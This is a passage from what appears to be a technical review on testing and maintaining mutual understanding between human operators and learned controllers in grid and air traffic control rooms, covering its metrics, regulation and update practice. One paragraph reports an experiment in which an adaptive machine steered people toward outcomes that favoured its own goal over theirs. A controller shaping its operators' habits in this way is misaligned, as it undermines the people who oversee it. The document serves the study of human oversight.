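Ten errors are too few to measure the share of errors an operator catches. An operator who catches 8 of 10 could have a true rate from about 44% to 97%. If the operator catches 32 of 40, the range narrows to about 64% to 91%. Testers therefore need far more errors than would occur in an ordinary week of operation.

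Testers can find some test cases by running the controller through thousands of simulated days and keeping the cases where it fails. This will miss any failure that the simulator cannot produce, so testers should add cases from incident records, such as the loss of the Mettlen-Lavorgo line, and faults they plant, such as a screen that shows an open breaker as closed. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) also stresses testing human-AI teams under abnormal conditions.

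The set also needs cases where a wrong theory that usually gives the right answer would give the wrong one. For example, a dispatcher who believes that the controller responds to wind could be tested on a calm day with a loaded line.

Operators who notice that a test contains many failures will become warier than they would be at work. Mixing in plenty of ordinary cases helps. Testers should also recalculate the results for the error rate they expect in service. If the controller errs once in 1,000 cases, operator A's rates would give about 100 needless takeovers and 0.8 useful ones per 1,000 cases. That would be intolerable in a control room, even though a 10% false-alarm rate looks good in the table.

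### Testing the operator's predictions

The tester pauses the simulation before the controller shows its recommendation and asks the dispatcher what the controller will do, what change in the measurements would make it do something else, and whether the dispatcher would take over. To check the second answer, the tester makes the change and runs the controller again. Checking the third requires knowing whether the controller's action was a mistake. Simulation can often settle that on a power grid, but in air traffic control, where several solutions may be safe, experienced instructors may have to judge.

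A raw score means little without a baseline. With a controller that recommends switching in 80% of overloads, a dispatcher who scores 90% has covered only half of the distance between always answering "switching" and a perfect score:

skill = (share right − baseline) / (1 − baseline) = (0.9 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.8) = 0.5

Another baseline is the dispatcher's own preference. Dispatchers may predict a controller by assuming that it will do what they would do. If the two would choose the same action in 70 of 100 cases, this assumption scores 70% without any knowledge of the controller. The tester should also ask what the dispatcher would do, preferably in a separate session, and report accuracy separately for the 30 cases where the two differ. This matters most for controllers with high strategic conformance, because operators who simply predict their own choices will look well informed.

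To learn whether a training course or an explanation caused operators' understanding of the agent, testers have to choose at random which operators receive it. They then test both groups in situations that neither has seen before.

### Testing the controller's predictions

Testers should use the same test in reverse to check an operator model. At each pause, the controller predicts the dispatcher's next action, and the tester compares the prediction with what the dispatcher does.

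The people in the test must be new to the model. With recordings from 12 dispatchers, engineers can train the model on 11, test it on the twelfth, and repeat this until each dispatcher has been left out once. If they instead hold back a random tenth of all the decisions, the model will have been trained on other decisions by every person in the test, and it can score well by recognising individual habits. Some models are meant to learn one person's habits. The networks trained on three of a participant's traffic runs and tested on the fourth had a fair test as personal models, but it could not show how well they would predict a stranger's decisions.

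Accuracy alone also hides overconfidence. Suppose two models predict whether dispatchers will switch or redispatch in 100 cases. Both sort the cases into the same two groups, but they attach different probabilities:

| Group | Dispatchers who switched | Model 1's prediction | Model 2's prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 cases | 90% | 90% | 99% |
| 40 cases | 40% | 40% | 10% |

If each model bets on the likelier action, both are right in 78 cases. A measure called the Brier score separates them. It is the average squared gap between the predicted probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the dispatcher switched and 0 if not:

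Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Model 1 scores 0.15 and model 2 scores 0.19, where lower is better. A baseline that always predicts the overall switching rate of 70% scores 0.21. Model 1's error is 29% lower than the baseline's, and model 2's is only 9% lower.

The table also checks calibration, because it compares each stated probability with what people did. Model 2 is badly calibrated in the lower row, where dispatchers switched four times as often as it predicted. Smaller errors can matter too. When the software was guessing whether an air traffic controller preferred wide turns, acting was better than asking only if the probability was above 96%. Software that reports 99% when the true probability is 90% would act when it should have asked.

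The baseline has to be strong. Engineers might try the overall frequencies, the dispatcher's last choice in a similar case, and what the written procedure prescribes. For example, the graph network that predicted air traffic controllers' workload did much better than a simple rule, but not much better than standard methods.

The tester should score goals, beliefs and attention separately. The planted breaker fault tests beliefs, because a model that assumes the dispatcher knows the true state of the grid will predict the wrong action. For attention, the tester can compare the controller's estimate of the dispatcher's response time with the actual time. Some sessions should also run with the operator model switched off, because an accurate model could still make no difference to the team's results, like the theory-of-mind capability in the shared-workspace experiment.

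### Comparing the team with each side alone

Good predictions should lead to good results, so the next test compares the operator alone, the controller alone, and both together on equivalent situations. The order of these conditions should vary between operators, or practice will inflate the results of whichever comes last.

Suppose that in these 100 cases, each operator chooses correctly 90% of the time after taking over. With operator A, the team makes about 3.7 errors, of which 2 are controller errors that A missed and about 1.7 are A's own. With operator B, the team makes 10 errors, no better than the controller alone, because B misses 8.3 controller errors and adds 1.7. The gain with A comes entirely from knowing when to step in. It would be smaller if the cases the controller gets wrong were also hard for people. If A chose correctly in only half of the 8 cases where A caught an error,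 the team would make about 6.9 errors.

The best-known evidence on such teams is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Compared with the stronger side alone, teams tended to do better when that side was the person and worse when it was the AI. One would expect this if people often can't tell which of a strong system's answers to reject.

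The experiments are now old, and few resemble a control room, but some later results look similar. In the 2025 blackjack study, people helped by the accurate model did clearly worse than that model would have done alone, and people helped by the weaker model did about as well as it would have alone. The 2026 Assistron trial is a partial exception, because people were much better at the task than the system, yet the combination completed slightly fewer subtasks than people using the joystick alone. The system reduced their effort, which may be worth a small loss in performance when someone is putting away groceries but would not be during surgery.

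All of those participants were lay people. Studies with professionals often lack a comparison group. The dermatology study had no clinicians working without the model. In the air traffic trials, researchers mostly measured whether people accepted or agreed with advice, so how well people and the system perform together remains an open question.

### Adding time pressure

An operator who can predict what the controller will do during a pause may be unable to do so while a line is overheating. The last round should therefore use new situations of the same kinds, with real deadlines and no pauses. Without pauses, testers can't ask questions, but they can record every takeover and when it happens.

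Suppose operator A's hit rate is 80% with 6 minutes of study and 30% with 2 minutes, while the false-alarm rate stays at 10%. A's d′ falls from 2.12 to 0.76. A has the knowledge but cannot use it quickly enough, so more rehearsal or a more restricted controller would probably help more than a longer explanation. Testers should repeat the round with a phone call or a burst of unrelated alarms, because a flood of alarms made the students in the chemical plant experiment less accurate.

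The controller's predictions about the operator also need testing under time pressure. An operator model fitted to calm sessions will probably overestimate how reliably a hurried dispatcher picks the better action, which makes the controller too confident in what it infers from the dispatcher's choices.

### Simulators for the test

AI4REALNET uses three open simulators. Grid2Op, the environment used in the power grid competitions, calculates power flows after each switching action or outage. Flatland, which the Swiss railway company SBB helped to create, moves trains over a grid of track cells, with random breakdowns that force rescheduling. BlueSky, from TU Delft, simulates air traffic. All three are good for producing thousands of situations and finding failures. A test with operators must also include the displays they normally use and the calls and alarms that compete for their attention.

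Researchers can run cheap pilot studies by putting a simplified task online. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (McDonald and Gonzalez, 2026) presents two tools, one for building small grid worlds with several agents and one for turning simulations into browser experiments. The second can run the simulation on the participant's own computer, which avoids the delay of sending every move to a server. In a timed test, that delay would be counted as part of the person's reaction time. These tools suit questions about wording or display format, but volunteers in a grid world cannot show how dispatchers would behave.

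BluebirdDT is much closer to air traffic controllers' actual work. It is a probabilistic digital twin of British en-route airspace, which means a simulation built to match that particular real system. It comes from Project Bluebird, a partnership between the air traffic provider NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. According to *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), it can replay historical traffic and models the fictional sector in which NATS trains beginners.

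The project checked that sector by feeding BluebirdDT the instructions from 46 trainee sessions at the NATS college and comparing the flight paths. Average errors were about a quarter of a nautical mile or less horizontally and under 40 feet vertically. Instructors had suggested limits of 2.5 miles and 500 feet because smaller errors were unlikely to create or remove a conflict. Between 92% and 100% of the aircraft in each exercise stayed within those limits, and the researchers checked the others by hand. Few studies of learned controllers test their simulator this directly. The check matters here because an exercise can't test how a conflict is handled if the simulator's errors remove that conflict.

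### Machine Basic Training

In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) used BluebirdDT to give software the same kind of exam that trainee air traffic controllers take. NATS's five-month Basic course, which follows British regulatory requirements, has about 30 simulator practice exercises and grades trainees on six competencies. Machine Basic Training, the version for software, keeps four of them: safety, controlling, planning and coordination with neighbouring sectors.

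Developers can run the practice exercises as often as they like, but the exam exercises stay hidden. In the exam, instructors watch an agent handle three 30-minute runs, grade each competency on a four-point scale and write down their reasons. A certified assessor then weighs the reports and rates each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory. There is no fixed pass mark, but the agent must be rated satisfactory in every competency to pass. An isolated slip is unlikely to make it fail, while a repeated flaw in technique may.

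Two agents took the exam. Hawk follows rules that its developers drew from interviews with experts, and Falcon searches for efficient flight paths with an optimisation algorithm. The table shows whether the assessor rated each competency satisfactory:

| Agent and exam | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Falcon, January 2025 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Hawk, January 2025 | No | No | No | No |
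| Hawk, August 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Neither agent passed. The safety result is the most instructive because the assessor's comments record no loss of separation by either agent, so a score that counted only such losses would have given both full marks. Trainees learn to ensure separation, which means giving instructions that would keep aircraft apart even if nobody said anything more. An agent that clears an aircraft to climb and relies on a later turn to avoid another one may never break the 5-mile rule, but the plan could fail if a pilot responds late. The assessor noted one unsafe instruction by Hawk and six failures to ensure separation.

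The developers also learned from the written reports what to fix. After the assessor criticised Hawk's short-term planning, they changed it to detect conflicts earlier and move aircraft into position in advance, and its forward planning was praised in the August report. However, some of the improvement may be specific to the January exercises if the August exam reused them.

Expert judgement is only useful if experts agree. At least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 runs, some by human trainees and some by agents. Their rankings had an average correlation of 0.59, where 1 would be perfect agreement. "Moderate" would be a fairer description of this agreement than "strong", the word Carvell and colleagues use, but it was far above what random grading would produce. The instructors were about as consistent when grading agents as when grading trainees.

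Machine Basic Training tests whether an agent controls air traffic well by human standards. It doesn't test mutual understanding, since nobody works with the agent during the exam. The two competencies it leaves out, communication and human factors, are the closest to teamwork. The agents send instructions through a software interface instead of by radio, and agreements with neighbouring sectors are already in place when a run begins.

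*A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) reports five mature agents, some of which use reinforcement learning, but the two rounds of exams covered only the rules-based and optimisation-based ones, so neither candidate was a learned controller. To extend the format, an examiner could pause a run, ask a trainee what the agent will do next, ask the agent what the trainee would do, and grade both answers.

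### What regulators require

The broadest legal requirement is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, under which providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, watch for malfunctions, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output correctly, and disregard, override or stop it. These abilities closely match the operator's half of mutual understanding. Article 14 does not require the system to understand the overseer, and it prescribes no test or score for the overseer's understanding.

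It also does not apply yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems listed as high-risk because of their use, including safety components in the supply of electricity, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in service on those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

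The amendment also narrowed the definition of "safety component". It now covers only systems that their providers intend to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, which excludes software meant solely for user assistance, performance optimisation or efficiency. A tool that advises dispatchers on cheaper ways to relieve congestion might therefore fall outside Article 14, even if dispatchers come to depend on it in emergencies.

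Technical standards could specify how to demonstrate effective oversight, but most are unfinished. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By then they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management.

Under the 2026 amendment, lawmakers must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements, including Article 14, into account when they write separate aviation rules for AI safety components. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed detailed specifications in November 2025. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would add these specifications to the rules for each area of aviation.

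The March 2024 version of EASA's concept paper gives guidance on assistance (Level 1) and human-AI teaming (Level 2), with conflict detection and resolution as an example of teaming. At Level 2, EASA expects the software to give its user explanations, and expects designers to balance the detail of an explanation against the effort of reading it. It also wants recordings good enough to show, after an accident, when cooperation between user and software broke down. The guidance has little precedent in air traffic control, where EASA found no existing requirement to consider human factors in equipment design.

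In June 2026, EASA (2026) proposed the first version of this guidance to cover reinforcement learning and opened it for comments until 12 August. The proposed version also covers advanced automation, where the user may be remote or absent.

EASA comes closer than the AI Act to asking for understanding in both directions. Under its 2024 objectives for teaming, designers should build software that forms its own picture of the situation and supports awareness shared with the user, but they do not have to measure how accurately the software predicts the person. In September, EASA (2026) suggested that aviation authorities ask about alerts, explanations, override and training, and about whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal operations. It did not suggest that they ask for evidence that the software's estimate of its user is right.

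## Keeping understanding current after deployment

A dispatcher's mental model of the controller can go out of date even if the dispatcher forgets nothing. Engineers retrain the controller, and the new version may handle the same overload differently. The grid also changes, so a controller that did badly whenever two northern lines were out may do well once a third line enters service, and start failing somewhere nobody has thought to monitor. When a dispatcher is replaced, the new one has no mental model of the controller, and the operator model still describes the person who left.

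Operators also lose skills they seldom use, as Bainbridge argued, and Mussi and colleagues add that people who only supervise quickly become less vigilant. Losing these skills weakens operators' understanding as well as their manual control, because to judge a recommendation they often have to work out the remedy themselves.

### A better controller and a worse team

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who uses software that predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. After a year, the doctor has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes mistakes on elderly patients, and the doctor has no reason to start checking those cases.

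The same could happen in a control room. With invented numbers, take 1,000 overloads. The old controller gets 50 wrong, all while two northern lines are out of service. Dispatchers know this, check every recommendation in that situation and catch 90% of the errors. The new version gets only 20 wrong, but 15 of those come on evenings when solar output falls quickly, which dispatchers have never needed to check:

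| | Old version | New version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Errors with two northern lines out | 50 | 5 |
| Errors on evenings with falling solar output | 0 | 15 |
| Errors that dispatchers catch | 45 | 4.5 |
| Errors that reach the grid | 5 | 15.5 |

The controller makes 60% fewer errors, but three times as many reach the grid because dispatchers now correct it about 5 times instead of 45. Someone who looked only at the number of overrides would be reassured by this drop.

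Bansal and colleagues tested how updating an AI affects team performance in a game where online workers decided whether objects were defective. Accepting the AI's recommendation earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. Players could instead have the correct answer computed, which earned nothing. The AI was right 80% of the time, so accepting every recommendation earned nothing on average, and players made money only by learning which objects it got wrong, such as blue squares. Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update raised the AI's accuracy to 85% for some teams. These teams did better if the update introduced no new errors, but if it did, they did worse than teams with no update because players had to learn the AI's weak points again. The game deliberately gave players no way to become experts at the task itself. A dispatcher might use their own expertise to recognise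 a bad recommendation, so new errors could do less harm in a control room.

Bansal and colleagues calculate a compatibility score, the share of cases the old version got right that the new one also gets right. In the grid example, this is 935 out of 950, or 98.4%. The score understates the risk because it weights every case equally, while the damage comes from the 15 errors in situations that dispatchers have stopped checking, so engineers should count those errors separately.

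Scores can also be much lower. When the researchers retrained a simple model for predicting deaths in hospital on 5,000 examples instead of 200, its overall performance improved but its compatibility score was only 40%. They propose an extra penalty in training for errors on cases the old version got right:

loss = usual loss + λ × (loss on cases the old version got right)

Raising λ improved compatibility at little cost in accuracy up to a point, after which the cost grew.

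After updating a grid controller, engineers have good reason to rerun the whole test set, because retesting only the cases in which the old version had low confidence can miss new errors. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined six updates of openly available language models and found that the old model's confidence only partly explained which answers went from right to wrong. Grid controllers may behave differently.

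### Co-learning and co-adaptation

In these examples the controller changes and the operator has to catch up. Some controllers also keep learning from the operator while the operator learns about them. *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (Kumar, Chen and Wang, 2024) reviews 77 studies of such pairs and notes that researchers sometimes use "co-learning" and "co-adaptation" interchangeably. It cites van Zoelen and colleagues, who define co-adaptation as partners adjusting their behaviour to the task and to each other. In their definition, co-learning alternates this with a second stage, in which the partners sustain the behaviour that works by communicating about it.

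A learned controller might start redispatching earlier because a dispatcher keeps doing so, while the dispatcher gradually leaves the first few minutes of an overload to the controller. The dispatcher and the engineers might not notice this co-adaptation. If the screen then displays the controller's new threshold for redispatching and the dispatcher confirms it, the two have begun to co-learn, and the next shift can learn the arrangement too.

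The evidence is limited. Most of the 77 studies took place in laboratories. The studies averaged about 20 participants up to 2019 and 32 after that. Kumar and colleagues counted only two that measured learning rates.

### Learning about a partner that has already changed

Say a dispatcher expects the controller to redispatch when a line reaches 100% of its rating, but it does so at 90%. After each overload, the dispatcher moves the expectation towards what the controller did, and the controller moves its threshold towards what the dispatcher expected. If the dispatcher closes a share a of the gap and the controller a share b, then

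next gap = (1 − a − b) × present gap

The table shows the dispatcher's expectation, then the controller's threshold:

| Overload | Both adjust fully | Both adjust halfway | Only the dispatcher adjusts, halfway |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100%, 90% | 100%, 90% | 100%, 90% |
| 2 | 90%, 100% | 95%, 95% | 95%, 90% |
| 3 | 100%, 90% | 95%, 95% | 92.5%, 90% |
| 4 | 90%, 100% | 95%, 95% | 91.3%, 90% |

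If the dispatcher and the controller each adjust fully to what the other used to do, they swap positions forever. They reach agreement fastest when the share of the gap the dispatcher closes (a) and the share the controller closes (b) add up to 1, but engineers can set only b. If the dispatcher overcorrects (a = 1.2) and the controller adjusts fully (b = 1), the gap grows by 20% each time. The two may also agree on the wrong value. If 90% was the right threshold, a pair that settled at 95% has lost half the extra margin.

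Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, studied the problem with three groups of 20 people. Each person moved a mouse or a finger to make a bar on a screen as short as possible, but the bar's height also depended on the hidden moves of a machine with a different goal. The first experiment varied only how fast the machine adapted. People paired with the slowest machine settled with it near a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing only its own move, while those paired with the fastest reached a point better for the person. The machine's best response in this game was to match the person's move, so a fast machine in effect followed a fixed rule that the person could learn and exploit.

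Keeping the controller's way of responding the same for long enough for people to learn it therefore matters more than slowing its adaptation, which is not always better. In the third experiment, the machine adjusted its way of responding and steered people to the outcome that was best for its own goal and worse for theirs, even though they responded sensibly throughout. A grid controller with a badly chosen reward could shift dispatchers' habits in the same way, which is a reason to restrict what it may change on its own.

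### Slower updates and frozen periods

The most direct evidence on how often to update a learned agent comes from brain–machine interfaces, in which a decoder turns a person's brain signals into movements, such as those of a cursor. Users learn to produce better signals while engineers or software adjust the decoder. According to *Neural Plasticity in Sensorimotor Brain–Machine Interfaces*, fully retraining the decoder every day disrupts users' learning, but users show similar signs of skill whether the decoder is updated occasionally or kept fixed. *Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces* gives a theoretical argument for keeping the decoder fixed. If it is the right decoder, the user and decoder can reach their best joint performance through the user's learning alone.

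A frozen controller can lose accuracy when conditions change. In the simulations in *Unsupervised adaptation of brain machine interface decoders* (2012), fixed decoders became much less accurate as the brain signals changed, while adaptive ones stayed stable. A frozen grid controller would face the same problem after a new power line opened. Having the operator and the agent take turns learning may also waste time. *A Human-Machine Joint Learning Framework to Boost Endogenous BCI Training* (2023) calls methods in which only one side learns at a time suboptimal, and reports successful online experiments in which both learned together. Engineers may not need to find an exact adaptation rate, since a fairly broad range of rates suited a given user in the simulations in *A Framework for Optimizing Co-adaptation in Body-Machine Interfaces*.

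Periods when the controller is frozen are still the safer default for a control room, because they make it possible to tell whether the operators or the controller changed. *From Neurons to Conversation* (2026), a review of speech interfaces, warns that when both sides adapt, it is hard to attribute an improvement to either. *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces* (2026) examines a procedure that estimates the user's behaviour while the decoder is fixed and updates the decoder between these periods. If dispatchers predict a frozen controller better in June than in April on equally hard cases, the controller's learning can't be the reason. A comparison across an update is harder to interpret, since dispatchers may behave differently only because the controller does.

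The right length for a frozen period will differ greatly between the two settings. Someone steering a cursor gets continuous feedback, while a dispatcher may see a particular kind of overload only twice a month. If the dispatcher needs ten examples to learn how the controller handles that overload, live experience alone would take five months. Simulator sessions can supply the examples sooner.

The operator model also needs updates because operators keep changing. *LIMIT* (2023) describes an interface that gives more weight to recent human data to follow a user who is adapting to it. In a control room, engineers could let the operator model learn in the background but deploy the new version only on announced dates. Otherwise the controller's behaviour would change while dispatchers believe it is frozen.

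### Announcing a change

Operators who are told only that the software has changed do not learn whether it has improved. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) asked 280 people recruited online to correct an agent that collected coloured balls and avoided lava on a grid. After each of five rounds of corrections, the software proposed a new policy. One group got the new policy automatically, with only a notice. The others watched the old and new policies side by side and could keep the old one.

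The choice of demonstration mattered most when the new policy was worse overall. People who saw both policies on the board they had just corrected chose correctly only 42.0% of the time, which is worse than chance. Those who saw the board on which the policies' scores differed most chose correctly 72.7% of the time. Yet the two groups were about equally satisfied with the explanations. Replaying the corrected board did help people judge whether the agent had improved on that board, so both kinds of demonstration are useful.

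The participants were lay people judging a simple game, and the software could find the most revealing board because it had access to the true score. On a power grid, engineers would have to search simulations for the largest differences. They should include situations where dispatchers now accept recommendations without checking, even if the average difference there is small.

Watching a controller while it is still learning is a less reliable way to keep one's understanding of it current. Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Can You See How I Learn?*, interviewed 9 people who watched a simulated agent learn, then gave questionnaires to 34 others who watched two simulated robots, one cleaning a room and one pushing a box of medication. People explained what they saw in terms of the learner's goals, knowledge, decisions and ways of learning. Their estimates of its progress followed the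 real learning curves, but they also attributed goals to it that it did not have. One interviewee thought the agent wanted to reach the exit as safely as possible, although its reward did not include safety. A dispatcher may likewise see correctly that a controller is improving but misunderstand what it is learning to do.

### Practice that keeps operators capable

When help hides a learner's mistakes, the learner may not improve. In *Proximal State Nudging*, Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tried to build driving assistance that also teaches. For each situation, their method estimates how much better a learner does with help than without it. A large difference suggests something the learner could master next, so the software steers towards such situations while still taking task performance into account.

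By May 2026, sixty people, mostly students, had taken part in one of two simulated tasks, racing or parallel parking. They practised with the new method, with ordinary blended assistance (80% expert, 20% driver) or alone, and drove without help before and after practising. When parking from an unfamiliar angle, the group using the new method improved about seven times as much as the blended group. In racing, its lap times improved about five times as much. It also had roughly half as many collisions as the group that practised alone.

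Practice alone produced the largest gain in lap time, and blended assistance was safer than the new method during parking practice. A sevenfold ratio can also result from a tiny gain in the comparison group. The paper presents its method as a remedy for skill loss, but it measured how much novices gained in a single session, not how much skilled drivers lost over months. Srivastava and colleagues cite other work documenting such losses in aviation, driving and surgery.

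Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, trained the coach by reinforcement learning. The learner and coach have different goals, unlike the person and machine in an assistance game, who share one reward. The learner wants a fast lap now, while the coach earns reward only when the learner's own skill rises, so it sometimes has to let the learner fail. The coach trained with simulated learners whose skill level could change after each success or failure. They followed the noisily rational model, with a β that grew with skill.

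Thirty-three people then practised flying a simulated racing drone for about 40 minutes, with one of three coaches:

| Coach | Reduction in lap time | Reduction in failures per lap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained to raise skill | 27.9% | 3.5 |
| Help that fades on a fixed schedule | 11.3% | 2.0 |
| Smallest correction needed for safety and success | 6.2% | 1.1 |

The first group's improvement was statistically significant on both measures, but the differences between groups were not (p between 0.09 and 0.16, 11 people per group). Nobody practised without a coach, which is a serious omission because practising alone produced the best lap times in the driving study.

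Both studies concern fast physical control, which is more like operating a surgical console than dispatching. They support letting trainees make recoverable mistakes in a simulator, but they do not show how often experienced operators need to practise. Mussi and colleagues propose keeping operators active in ordinary work as well, as "directors" who instruct AI agents instead of watching them, but they did not test this design.

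### A maintenance routine

None of this research tested a complete routine with working operators. The one below combines its findings with engineering judgement, and all the intervals are judgement:

| Step | When | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log and replay recommendations | Continuously, with a monthly review | Judgement |
| Rerun all test cases and count new errors where operators no longer check | Before every update | Evidence from online workers and language models |
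| Show operators the largest differences and let them object | Before every update | Evidence from lay volunteers |
| Freeze the controller between updates | At least until operators pass a retest | Evidence from brain–machine interfaces |
| Retest operators' predictions | After an update, a major grid change or a long absence, and otherwise every six months | Judgement |
| Retest the operator model on people new to it | On the same occasions, and when several staff change | Judgement |
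| Practise without the controller | Every three months, and sooner if unaided results fall | Evidence that novices gain from practice |
| Return to an earlier version | After a serious new error that operators did not catch | Judgement |

Each log entry should record the versions of the controller and operator model, the measurements received, the recommendation and its alternatives, and the action the operator model predicted. It should also record what the operator did, how long that took, the reason for any override, and the outcome. Engineers can then run an old case through a new version and see whether the recommendation would have changed.

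They should replay accepted recommendations as well as rejected ones, because the errors that reached the grid are among the accepted ones. In the earlier example, the new version's 15.5 uncaught errors are about 1.6% of the accepted recommendations. A random sample of 100 accepted recommendations would miss all of these errors about one time in five, so it is better to simulate every case and have people examine the suspicious ones.

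A sudden rise in overrides is worth investigating. If dispatchers normally override 10 of 200 recommendations a month, chance alone will rarely produce 20. The cause might be a worse controller, a change in the grid or a new dispatcher with different habits, so engineers should use the logged reasons for the overrides to decide whether to retest the software or the dispatchers. A fall in overrides after an update needs the same attention, since dispatchers may be checking the wrong cases.

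Going back to an earlier version is also an update. Dispatchers who have learned the new version's weaknesses need a reminder of the old one's, and engineers have to test the old version on the current grid because it may have been trained before the latest line opened. If neither version is safe, dispatchers have to return to manual control, which Mussi and colleagues require as a fallback. Supervisors should therefore order extra manual practice as soon as dispatchers' performance without the controller starts to decline, while the controller is still working well.
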